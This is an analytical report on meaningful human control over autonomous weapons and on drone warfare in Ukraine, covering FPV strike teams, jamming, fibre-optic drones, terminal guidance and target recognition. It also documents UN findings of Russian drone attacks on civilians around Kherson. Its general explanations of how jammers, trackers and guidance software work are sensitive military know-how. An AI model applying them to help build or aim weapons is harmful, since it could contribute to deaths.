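In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre thought these rival standards were unrealistic, objecting that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult and that they cannot call back a rock once it is thrown.

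Horowitz and Scharre are right that requiring "full" awareness asks too much, but a thrown rock is a poor comparison for a weapon that searches. A rock is in the air for seconds and lands roughly where the thrower aimed, whereas a loitering munition may circle for an hour while people come and go below. They also required that a definition not exclude weapons already in uncontroversial use, so their account was unlikely to rule out the Phalanx. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), told governments that it was describing existing practice, not saying whether the concept of meaningful human control was useful or necessary.

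In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted a theory from the philosophy of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, and so may not be to blame for staying inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the weapon as part of the decision process and derived two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

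**Tracking** requires the system, including the people and procedures around the weapon, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Testing for it means asking how the system would behave if the facts were different, such as whether it would detect children at the target and change its behaviour, and whether it would avoid a false report if there were none. A good record is not enough, because a system may get the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

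**Tracing** requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one designer or user who properly understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander may be responsible for what a weapon does after they can no longer intervene. If nobody understood the weapon well enough, the condition is not met and there may be a responsibility gap.

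Neither condition guarantees that an attack is morally right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

### A 20-minute search for armoured vehicles

Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a square of farmland, two kilometres on each side, for 20 minutes and attack the first armoured vehicle its software recognises. The drone carries one warhead, and jamming prevents anyone from recalling it. The residents have left, and scouts saw no civilians or friendly vehicles there half an hour ago. This is close to the mission in the British doctrine paper. Neither account discusses this mission, but their conditions can be applied to it.

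The officer probably has meaningful control in Horowitz and Scharre's sense, because the decision is deliberate, the officer knows the ground, and armoured vehicles are nearly always military objectives. Much depends on testing, because the officer has to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for a personnel carrier in similar light and terrain.

Tracking is harder to satisfy. A drone that recognises only the outline of an armoured vehicle would attack even if the vehicle were an ambulance or its crew had climbed out to surrender. Planners can meet part of the condition, for example by confirming that no ambulances are working in the area, but they cannot rule out a surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may need only a reasonable level of reliability, so the mission might still satisfy tracking if surrender were very unlikely. It satisfies tracing if the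 officer had learned about these failures in training and accepted responsibility for the risk.

Changing one feature of the mission at a time gives different verdicts:

| Change to the mission | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|
| Any lorry, not only armoured vehicles | Fails, because the officer cannot know which lorries are military | Fails tracking, because shape does not show what a lorry is carrying |
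| A square 20 km on each side | Doubtful, because the officer cannot know so much ground well | Doubtful, because the drone will meet more situations that its software cannot handle |
| Six hours instead of 20 minutes | Probably fails, because the scouts' report is soon out of date | Probably fails tracking, because nobody can respond to changes |
| Residents still living there | Probably fails, because the officer cannot predict the harm around an unknown point of impact | Fails tracking unless the drone can detect civilians and hold its fire |

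Area and duration matter partly because they determine how many harmless objects the drone will examine. Suppose its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for an armoured one, and each error is independent of the others. If the drone examines two tractors before it finds a tank, the chance that it attacks a tractor is about 1 percent. The chance of attacking a civilian vehicle rises to about 10 percent if it examines 20 of them, and to about 87 percent if it examines 400 in a town. The software is equally accurate in all three cases, so a test score is not enough to determine whether the officer has control.

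The boundary of the square does not protect people who enter it after launch. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 20 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a family far from the square at launch could be inside it before the search ends. The officer therefore needs to know about the roads leading in as well as the fields. CNAS (2016) likewise attributed the new legal and ethical questions to a weapon's freedom to select targets over a wide area.

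A drone with six bombs would also conflict with Article 36's limit on multiple attacks. The officer would make one decision at launch, but the sixth bomb might fall in quite different surroundings from the first.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to be law

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Governments could sign a treaty requiring it and still build whatever weapons they liked. Horowitz and Scharre also found that some supporters saw it as a way to ensure compliance with existing law, while others wanted a new rule that would prohibit some weapons even if armies could use them lawfully. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wanted to define the phrase more precisely, agreed that its supporters had not settled what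 it should require.

Defenders of "meaningful human control" can reply that the law of war already depends on open terms, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, and that armies work out their meaning through manuals, training and practice. Article 36 had offered the phrase as a subject for negotiation, and its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked governments to say what kind of control people should have and at what point it would cease to be meaningful. Others proposed more specific tests. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* recommended judging each system by time, geography and discernment.

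The comparison with "excessive" is only partly convincing. Under the proportionality rule, a commander at least knows what to compare, whereas "meaningful human control" does not specify what the person must control or how much control is enough. The comparison is more convincing for a treaty that adds limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians, because a lawyer can check those limits against an order or a weapon's settings. But neither theory explains why 20 minutes should be acceptable and 40 should not. Governments would have to negotiate such figures or leave them to commanders.

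## Cheap piloted drones change the war in Ukraine, 2022–2025

The drones that changed the war in Ukraine had much less autonomy than the weapons campaigners and philosophers had been arguing about. Human pilots steered almost all of them by video and chose their targets. The drones mattered because they were cheap and numerous. A few soldiers could now carry out a guided strike for several hundred dollars.

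When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's best-known armed drone was the Turkish TB2, which Azerbaijan had used in Nagorno-Karabakh. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes how much smaller drones took over. By spring 2022, Ukrainian soldiers were flying Mavic quadcopters, which the Chinese company DJI sells to consumers, to find Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. They adapted some Mavics to drop small munitions, but mainly used them to find targets for other weapons. From early 2023, FPV drones, which hobbyists had developed for racing, gave soldiers a cheap way to hit the targets the Mavics found.

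### How a strike team works

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes the work of a Ukrainian FPV team first-hand. Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, volunteered on the team for six months in 2024 and 2025 in the Donbas, the eastern region where much of the heaviest fighting has taken place.

FPV drones are fast and unstable and cannot really hover, which makes them bad at searching, so an attack starts with a reconnaissance drone. Someone watching its video reports a target, and commanders then ask the FPV team for a sortie. The team may decline because of the weather, a technical fault or radio interference. If it accepts, it may still wait half an hour for a free frequency, because as many as a dozen teams can share a handful of them.

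The pilot watches the drone's video through goggles from up to 10 kilometres away. The drone carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Jajcay's drones had no satellite navigation or compass, so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and on spoken directions from a navigator, who could usually see video from both the FPV and the drones tracking the target. The end of the flight is the hardest part because hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends, and the pilot can lose control just before impact.

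In the best conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from the request to the strike. He estimates that a well-trained mortar crew can strike in less than five, and mortars also work in darkness, fog and jamming, which ground most FPV drones. But an FPV pilot usually sees the target until the last moments and can follow a vehicle that drives away or break off the attack, while a mortar crew fires at a position on a map. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Jajcay acknowledged that mortars have trouble hitting moving vehicles and targets inside bunkers.

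Each sortie used about $500 worth of equipment, compared with less than $100 for a mortar shell. Jajcay's team hit its target in 43 percent of sorties, so each hit cost nearly $1,200. He does not say how many shells a mortar crew needs for a hit, but at these prices the mortar is cheaper if its crew can do the same damage with fewer than about a dozen. Larger guns compare less well, because Western manufacturers charge several thousand dollars for a standard 155 mm artillery shell.

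Jajcay came home disillusioned. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or reusable drone had already hit, and fewer than one in ten achieved something only an FPV drone could have done. He would advise NATO armies to put mortars first, but Kostiuk and colleagues warn NATO countries against playing down drones and falling behind Russia.

They disagree partly because they have different armies in mind. Jajcay asks which weapon best suits a given target when an army has plenty of each. Ukraine ran short of artillery shells in 2023 and 2024, but its workshops could assemble FPV drones from commercial parts. The drones were therefore valuable to Ukraine even if artillery was better against most targets.

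### How many drones each side makes

Kostiuk and colleagues put drone production on both sides in the thousands by the end of 2022, in the tens of thousands in 2023 and in the millions by 2025. For 2024, they give President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure of more than 2 million FPV drones for Ukraine alone. CSIS puts Ukraine's output that year at nearly 2 million drones. The Ukrainian defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

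Figures for Russia are scarcer. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024. By November 2025, Russia and Ukraine were each making several million drones a year, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025).

Most of these numbers come from governments at war, which want to impress their allies and their enemy. The numbers also mix FPV drones with other types, and actual production with capacity. Ukraine said in late 2024 that it could make 4 million drones a year, according to *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor. But Kostiuk and colleagues found that the government could afford only about a third of what the country's entire arms industry could produce. Jajcay estimated that a quarter of the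 drones that reached the front had a fault that prevented them from taking off, and his comrades stripped many of those for spare parts.

Both countries depend on China for chips, magnets, motors and batteries, so Chinese export controls can limit the output of either.

### What share of losses drones cause

By the winter of 2024–2025, small drones accounted for an estimated 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems, according to *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a 2025 report by Watling and Reynolds for the British defence institute RUSI. The percentage covers equipment, not soldiers. Watling and Reynolds visited five Ukrainian brigades and several assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts in November 2024 and January 2025. They describe the report as a series of field notes, not an academic study, and it relies on what people on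 the Ukrainian side told them.

Estimates for casualties tend to be higher. Kostiuk and colleagues write that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and between 70 and 80 percent in 2025, citing a single interview with Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a drone platoon. He is well placed to know what happens in his own sector, but he cannot count the casualties along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. The Australian Army Research Centre gives about 80 percent and calls the evidence for the dominance of drones "unambiguous", which is too strong for figures with this kind of origin. Jajcay considered 60 to 70 percent broadly accurate, but noted that the figure does not separate FPV drones from other types.

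Many losses are hard to attribute to a single weapon. If a mortar disables a vehicle and an FPV drone then burns it, either could count as the cause, and Jajcay's team mostly flew missions of this kind. A count based on video favours the FPV drone because it films its own attack and a mortar shell does not. For other strikes, counting only the weapon that hit the target understates the role of drones. The Australian Army Research Centre credits drones with 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, so drones had found many of the tanks that artillery destroyed.

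The share also depends on how much other weapons are fired. Suppose drones and artillery each destroy 50 vehicles a month. If a shortage of shells halves the artillery's total, the drones' share rises from 50 to 67 percent, even though drones destroy no more vehicles than before.

Drones probably caused more than half of the losses in the sectors these observers knew. The evidence is too limited to say whether the figure for the whole front was 60 or 80 percent.

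### The kill zone

Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the strip along the front where drones see and attack almost anything that moves. Kostiuk and colleagues describe several enemy drones watching each kilometre of the line. Infantry move in groups of two or three, because a larger group is a more attractive target, and they need cover overhead as well as in front. In a 2026 discussion of the fighting on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, a speaker described men who spend their time underground, always on edge and unable to go outside.

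The zone has deepened as drones have gained range. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* quotes a member of a Ukrainian drone unit who gave the intended depth as 20 kilometres. At that depth, drones endanger drivers, medics, repair crews and relief troops well beyond the trenches.

Russian forces began systematically attacking Ukrainian supply routes with FPV drones and loitering munitions in early 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2025). Armies have traditionally used aircraft to attack the roads, bridges and depots just behind a front, a practice called battlefield air interdiction. Cheap drones now achieve part of the same effect. ISW (2026) credits a Russian drone organisation called Rubikon with developing the method. The aim was to keep supplies and replacements from reaching Ukraine's forward troops, weakening them until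 Russian forces could destroy or capture them.

Drone crews have become important targets. A crew has to work fairly close to the front, and its radio signals and drone flights can give away its position. Both armies search for the other side's crews, and Rubikon specializes in this. Killing a crew does more lasting damage than shooting down a $500 drone, because pilots are hard to replace. The basic Ukrainian course takes about five weeks, and Jajcay says it can take months to train a highly proficient pilot.

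Neither army can easily gather a large force for an attack under this much observation. The analytical website Re: Russia considers this the underlying cause of the stalemate. It estimates that in 2025 Russia took between 4,000 and 5,000 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and had more than 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded.

Drones may not have the same effect in other wars. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute drones' dominance in Ukraine partly to both sides' weak air power, and caution against treating drones as a replacement for conventional air power. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributed Ukraine's stronger defence in 2026 partly to improved drone use, but much more to better coordination of drones with infantry and artillery.

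### Ground robots and the attack near Lyptsi

Lorries are easy to spot, so armies now use drones and ground robots for some transport. Large multirotor drones, which soldiers nickname "Baba Yaga" after a witch in Slavic folklore, can carry 20 to 40 kilograms of bombs or supplies. Operators drive wheeled and tracked robots by remote control from a safer place. These robots take ammunition and food forward, bring wounded soldiers back, and lay and clear mines.

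With a ground robot, no driver or stretcher-bearer has to make the journey, but a wounded passenger is still exposed to attack. The robot is as visible to enemy drones as a lorry, and its radio link often fails on the last stretch. Kostiuk and colleagues considered ground robots experimental and well behind aerial and sea drones.

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending in infantry. CSIS describes it as the first fully unmanned operation. Dozens of ground robots and FPV drones took part. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, while the drones supported them from above. The robots and drones destroyed the Russian positions, and the surviving robots then drove back behind Ukrainian lines.

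People controlled the machines remotely throughout, so the attack was unmanned only in that the attackers were elsewhere. The same is true of a Reaper strike, although these operators were far closer and their equipment was far cheaper. The attack did not show whether robots could hold the ground they had cleared, because these robots withdrew.

At the end of 2025, another Ukrainian unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, carried out a similar operation on a smaller scale. According to the Snake Island Institute, the brigade loaded a single supply robot with anti-tank mines and drove it more than 20 kilometres by remote control while Russian FPV drones tried to stop it. The operators then detonated the mines, destroying a fortified position inside a building. Here too, people chose the target and when to detonate the mines.

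### Why hit rates differ so widely

Published hit rates for piloted FPV drones range from about 10 percent to 50 percent. Jajcay's records show that the hit rate for a single team can span almost that whole range, depending on what counts as a success and which missions count as attempts.

| What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|
| The drone hits its target, whether or not the charge explodes | About 53% of sorties flown |
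| The drone hits its target and the charge explodes | 43% of sorties flown |
| The same, but including missions the team had to decline | 20–30% of missions requested |
| The drone does something no other weapon could have done | Under 10% of missions |

The highest figure also counts the roughly 10 percent of sorties in which the drone struck the target but its charge failed. The range of 20 to 30 percent implies that the team turned down about 30 to 55 percent of the missions commanders requested. Those refusals matter to a commander who needs a bunker destroyed today, though an engineer trying to improve the drone may reasonably leave them out.

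Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of Jajcay's sorties. Jamming by his own side accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 percent. If no sortie is counted twice, about 10 percent remain for crashes, misses, flat batteries and other causes.

Most FPV units hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets, according to an official cited in *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*, a Reuters report (Hunder, 2024). GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* identifies the official as Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a government body that supports defence start-ups. The rate had fallen, mainly because of jamming, and could be as low as 10 percent for new pilots. Watling and Reynolds found that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill, and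 that most of those that struck an armoured vehicle did not destroy it.

CSIS gives a lower range, 10 to 20 percent, for drones without guidance software. It also reports that units needed eight or nine of these drones per target, consistent with a rate of about 12 percent. CSIS interviewed manufacturers as well as soldiers, and anyone promoting guidance software has an interest in making the rate without it look low. Makarchuk predicted that AI would raise the rate to around 80 percent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads a company that makes guidance software, told The Kyiv Independent that the software had raised one brigade's rate from 20 percent to 80. Jajcay had no product to sell, but his figures come from one team in one sector.

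Crews also cannot confirm some hits. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian software company, told Reuters that crews could not always see the result of a strike near heavily jammed targets. Reported hit rates therefore depend partly on whether units count these strikes as hits or misses.

The hit rate affects how many drones a commander needs for an attack. If each drone has a 43 percent chance of hitting, five drones give a better than 90 percent chance of at least one hit. If each has a 10 percent chance, it takes 22. These figures assume that each failure is independent, which is often untrue. For example, a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the later ones too.

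### The attacks on civilians in Kherson

A drone pilot watching live video has a better chance than an artillery crew of noticing that a target is a civilian. Around the southern city of Kherson, Russian pilots used live video to chase and kill civilians.

Ukraine recaptured Kherson in November 2022, but Russian forces stayed on the opposite bank of the Dnipro river. In *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians since July 2024 in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of riverbank. The commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos and established where 124 of them were filmed. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

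The pilots mostly used modified consumer drones, which dropped explosives and flew back for reuse. In September 2024, a 23-year-old woman cycling into Kherson noticed a drone behind her and tried to escape, but it dropped an explosive that injured her leg. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before attacking. In October 2024, a drone in the village of Veletenske hit an ambulance that had come for a woman wounded by shelling. A second ambulance arrived, and another drone set it on fire with its driver inside.

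The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine relied largely on the attackers' own footage for its findings on intent. Telegram channels that it linked to Russian units published hundreds of videos from the drones' cameras, often with music and threats. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the people on camera were visibly civilian. The commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scenes of the incidents it investigated. The channels also published a map of a "red zone" and declared any vehicle inside it a legitimate target. Under the law of war, such a declaration does not make civilian vehicles legitimate targets, because civilians who ignore a warning to leave are still civilians.

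The commission found that the individual attacks were war crimes, and that the killings were murder as a crime against humanity because they were widespread, systematic and part of an organised policy. It also found that the attacks' main purpose was to spread terror, and that publishing videos of the victims was the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity.

In October 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported the same pattern across three regions, over more than 300 kilometres. Local authorities there had counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. Drone operators had also struck houses, hospitals, aid distribution points and fire crews, and sometimes sent drones back to stop neighbours from putting out a fire. The commission interviewed 226 people for the report, which also covered deportations, and established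 where 247 videos were filmed. It concluded that Russian forces were trying to drive people out, and that the attacks therefore also amounted to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer. It identified several of the drone units, along with their operators and commanders.

The footage is strong evidence about the attacks it records, because it shows what the pilots saw and the commission checked some of the videos against the accounts of the people in them. It cannot show what proportion of Russian drone strikes were aimed at civilians, because the attackers chose which videos to publish.

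These pilots met much of Article 36's proposed standard for meaningful human control. They had good information about their targets and started each attack deliberately. But accountability was missing, because the commission knew of no step by the Russian authorities to stop the attacks. The Kherson attacks therefore support Arkin's view that people commit atrocities even when they can see clearly. They give less support to his remedy, because an army that tells its pilots to hit any vehicle in a red zone could give a machine the same instruction.

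Russian authorities have accused Ukraine of similar drone attacks on civilians in areas that Russia occupies. The commission investigated but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the territory, feared for the safety of witnesses and received no reply to its questions from Moscow.

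## Jamming moves the last kilometre of flight to software, 2023–2025

The Russian pilots around Kherson needed a working radio link to chase a cyclist or wait for a car door to open, but at the front that link often fails. Enemy jamming brought down almost a third of Jajcay's sorties, and he considered the unreliable link by far the greatest obstacle to using FPV drones well. Between 2023 and 2025 both armies tried two remedies. The first was to connect the drone to its pilot by optical fibre, which keeps a person in control until impact. The second was terminal guidance, in which the pilot chooses the target and software flies the rest of the way.

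### Why the link fails near the target

A piloted drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and one carrying video back. At the frequencies these drones use, radio waves travel roughly in straight lines, so the drone and the pilot's antenna need a fairly clear path between them. They usually have one while the drone is high up, but as it descends towards a target, trees, buildings and hills get in the way, and at long range so does the curve of the earth. Engineers call the distance at which this happens the radio horizon.

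Jajcay's team sometimes got round the problem by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it on after the signal was lost. This method was much less precise against small targets such as a window or a cellar entrance. A second drone hovering higher up can relay the signals, but CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable.

Electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of the radio and satellite signals that drones depend on, makes the last kilometre of flight even harder. A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies so that the drone's receiver cannot pick out the pilot's commands. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the noise reaches the drone 2,500 times more strongly than the commands do, and this ratio grows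 as the drone gets closer to the jammer.

According to CSIS, Russian forces use portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or position within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment with its own generators to disrupt a much wider area. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, also lists tactical jammers with ranges of 3 to 5 kilometres and of 15 to 20. A drone that can fly the last kilometre on its own can defeat a portable jammer on a tank, but a jammer that covers the whole sector may cut the link before the pilot has found a target.

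Jamming also disrupts the drones of the side doing it. Jajcay recalls that Ukrainian infantry carried small jammers and often switched them on when they heard a drone, before finding out whose it was. When the Russians jammed an area, their own radio-controlled drones could not fly there either.

Pilots responded by moving to less common frequencies or using radios that hop between frequencies. Jammers then had to cover more of the spectrum with more power, and Molloy found they still left gaps along the front. Some radio-controlled drones therefore kept getting through, but teams could rarely be sure which ones would.

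### Optical fibre

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre, about as thin as a human hair, that unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so jammers have no effect and hills do not block the signal. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) compares it with the TOW, an American anti-tank missile from the Cold War that trails a wire.

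A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when a spool of just 500 metres cost about $1,000. Russia was the first to use these drones widely. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, documented Russian ones in March 2024, and that August Russia deployed them in Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukrainian troops had just entered. Russia used them to watch and attack the supply roads until "our logistics just collapsed", as a Ukrainian medic told the Kyiv Independent.

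Russian engineers turned to fibre partly because they were disappointed with software. According to the Kyiv Independent, both sides were already developing programs to recognise or lock on to targets, but these were often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware. Ukraine adopted fibre more slowly. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, who commanded a leading drone regiment, estimated that only about one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using it effectively.

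With fibre, the pilot has a sharp picture all the way to the target and can fly into a hangar or down a staircase, where a radio signal would be lost. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours, because it has no radio transmitter draining the battery. Soldiers get less warning, because many of the detectors they carry pick up a drone's radio signals, and the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* points out that a drone on a cable is hard to find that way.

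The disadvantages come mostly from the spool. Carrying it requires a bigger frame, stronger motors and a larger battery, so the drone is slower, less agile and easier to shoot down. The pilot cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. In the woods of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly slowly to keep the fibre off the trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot some of the drones down with shotguns. The used fibre stays on the ground, where it shines in sunlight and can lead the enemy back to the launch site. Around the city of Pokrovsk, there was so much fibre that it wound around vehicles' wheels and stopped them.

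Range has increased, but the longer fibre adds weight. In spring 2025 a Ukrainian team commander told the Kyiv Independent that most of his spools held 10 kilometres of fibre and that his team was still testing 20-kilometre ones. Molloy gives 15 to 25 kilometres as typical by January 2026, and an expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) knew of 50-kilometre cables.

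Jajcay estimated in mid-2025 that a drone with 10 kilometres of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. Both armies now buy their fibre from China, since Ukraine has never made any and destroyed Russia's only factory in spring 2025. They compete for it with companies building data centres. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) reports that Chinese fibre rose from $2.33 a kilometre in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026. It also quotes a Ukrainian soldier who said that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to $2,500. Fifty kilometres of fibre at $5.83 costs about $290, so the price of the raw fibre cannot explain most of that increase. More expensive cable strengthens the case for software that doesn't need it.

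### From marking a target to impact

An attack with terminal guidance begins like any other FPV attack, though some systems help the pilot search by enlarging part of the picture. In a demonstration that CSIS watched, the pilot found a moving lorry and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the lorry, and the software took over flying. The system came from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance module cost $50 to $100.

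The software first stores the patch of image inside the square as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. In the camera's next frame, the lorry has shifted slightly and looks a little larger. The software compares the stored patch with the parts of the new frame close to where the lorry was, and takes the best match as the lorry's new position. It then updates the stored patch, because a lorry looks quite different from 50 metres than from 500. The cycle repeats many times a second.

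Each new position goes to the controller, the program that adjusts the motors. If the patch has drifted left, the controller turns the drone left until the patch is back in the middle of the picture. A drone that flies forward while keeping a stationary target centred will eventually hit it. If the target is moving, the drone must constantly correct its course or aim for where the target will be. According to CSIS, the drone has the most time for corrections when it chases a vehicle from behind, because both are moving the same way, and the least when it meets one head-on.

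If the radio link survives after lock-on, the pilot may still be able to adjust the attack. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, allows small corrections, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone continues on its own. VGI-9 also has a mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area, so that the pilot can regain control on the far side and look for a target there.

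The software would follow anything the pilot marked, even a haystack or an ambulance, so a human still decides what to attack. But once the radio link is jammed, the pilot can no longer change that decision. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes a minute to cover a kilometre, and in that minute the lorry's driver might get out with raised hands or an ambulance might pull up alongside. The law requires an attacker to cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful, which the pilot could not do without a link. With a fibre-optic drone, the other remedy for jamming, the pilot could still turn away.

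### Recognising targets and finding the way

Manufacturers and journalists often use "AI drone" for any machine with software of this kind, including two functions that are separate from terminal guidance.

Automatic target recognition identifies what the camera shows. Developers train a program on many labelled pictures so that it can give objects in new pictures a label and a score, such as "tank, 85 percent". The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its program to distinguish infantry, artillery, tanks and trucks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. The software can point out a vehicle under a net that a tired pilot would miss. The drone selects its own target only if it attacks without waiting for a person to confirm the match.

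In visual navigation, software locates the drone by matching roads, rivers and contours in its camera footage to stored satellite images, as the Ukrainian defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Long-range drones need this because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. CSIS describes a 60-kilometre-wide belt of electronic warfare equipment along the Russian border, and flight plans with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences.

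A drone may have one of these functions without the others. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, could fly parts of its route by itself when CSIS studied it, but people mostly steered the final approach. With a guided FPV drone, a person flies most of the route and software flies the last part.

| Function | What the software compares | What it produces | Common causes of failure |
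|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Each video frame with the patch the pilot marked | Steering towards the patch | Smoke or trees hide the target, or the patch slips onto the background |
| Automatic target recognition | Objects in the picture with patterns learned from labelled examples | A label and a score | Decoys, camouflage, new paint, too few pixels |
| Visual navigation | The ground below with stored satellite images | The drone's position | Snow, fog, ground with few landmarks |

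### Why the software misses

Distance is the most basic difficulty. Suppose a drone's camera has a 90-degree view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres the picture covers a kilometre of ground, so a seven-metre tank is between four and five pixels across. The tank is about 22 pixels across at 100 metres and about two at one kilometre. A Ukrainian drone programmer who goes by Jack said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that recognition becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels across. A lens with a narrower view puts more pixels on the target but makes searching harder. Better sensors, especially thermal ones, are expensive for a drone that flies once.

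The pilot and the software work from the same picture. Locking on from a kilometre away helps the drone escape a jammer, but the pilot may be marking a target that is only a smudge on the screen. Someone else has to identify it, usually from the video of a reconnaissance drone closer by. As lock-on ranges grow, the human decision depends more on the reconnaissance video and less on the attacking drone's own.

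A tracker can also lose a target it has locked on to. Russia introduced this kind of software in 2023 on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The video does not show why, but a little of the background may have got into the stored patch with each update until the software was following the debris.

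Fog, rain and darkness degrade the picture for every function. Snow also hampers programs that depend on what things normally look like, because it changes the appearance of vehicles and the landscape. Developers can include winter pictures in the training data, but they cannot anticipate everything an enemy will do. Ukraine attacked Russian bombers in June 2025 with drones smuggled into the country, and Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that Russia then repainted its aircraft and laid tyres on them so that they would no longer match the stored images. A pilot who recognised a repainted bomber could still mark it, and terminal guidance would follow it as well as before.

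If a pilot mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, the software will steer the drone into the decoy. CSIS lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, but also reports that recognition software can identify some that fool the human eye. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with recognition software regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, even after training on plenty of footage of Russian tanks.

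Manufacturers' accuracy figures need care for a similar reason. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identified Russian vehicles with more than 80 percent certainty. That figure is the score the model itself gives a picture. A commander can judge from it how often the model is right only if someone has checked that identifications scored at 80 percent are correct about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking a tractor for a tank is also worse than missing a tank, because it may kill a farmer rather than just waste a flight.

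### How much guidance improved results

The most often cited figures for terminal guidance come from a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She reported that terminal guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit could often achieve its aim with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Software could recognise a target and lock on from an average of about one kilometre away in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions, up from 300 metres. An operator could learn to use such a system in less than a day.

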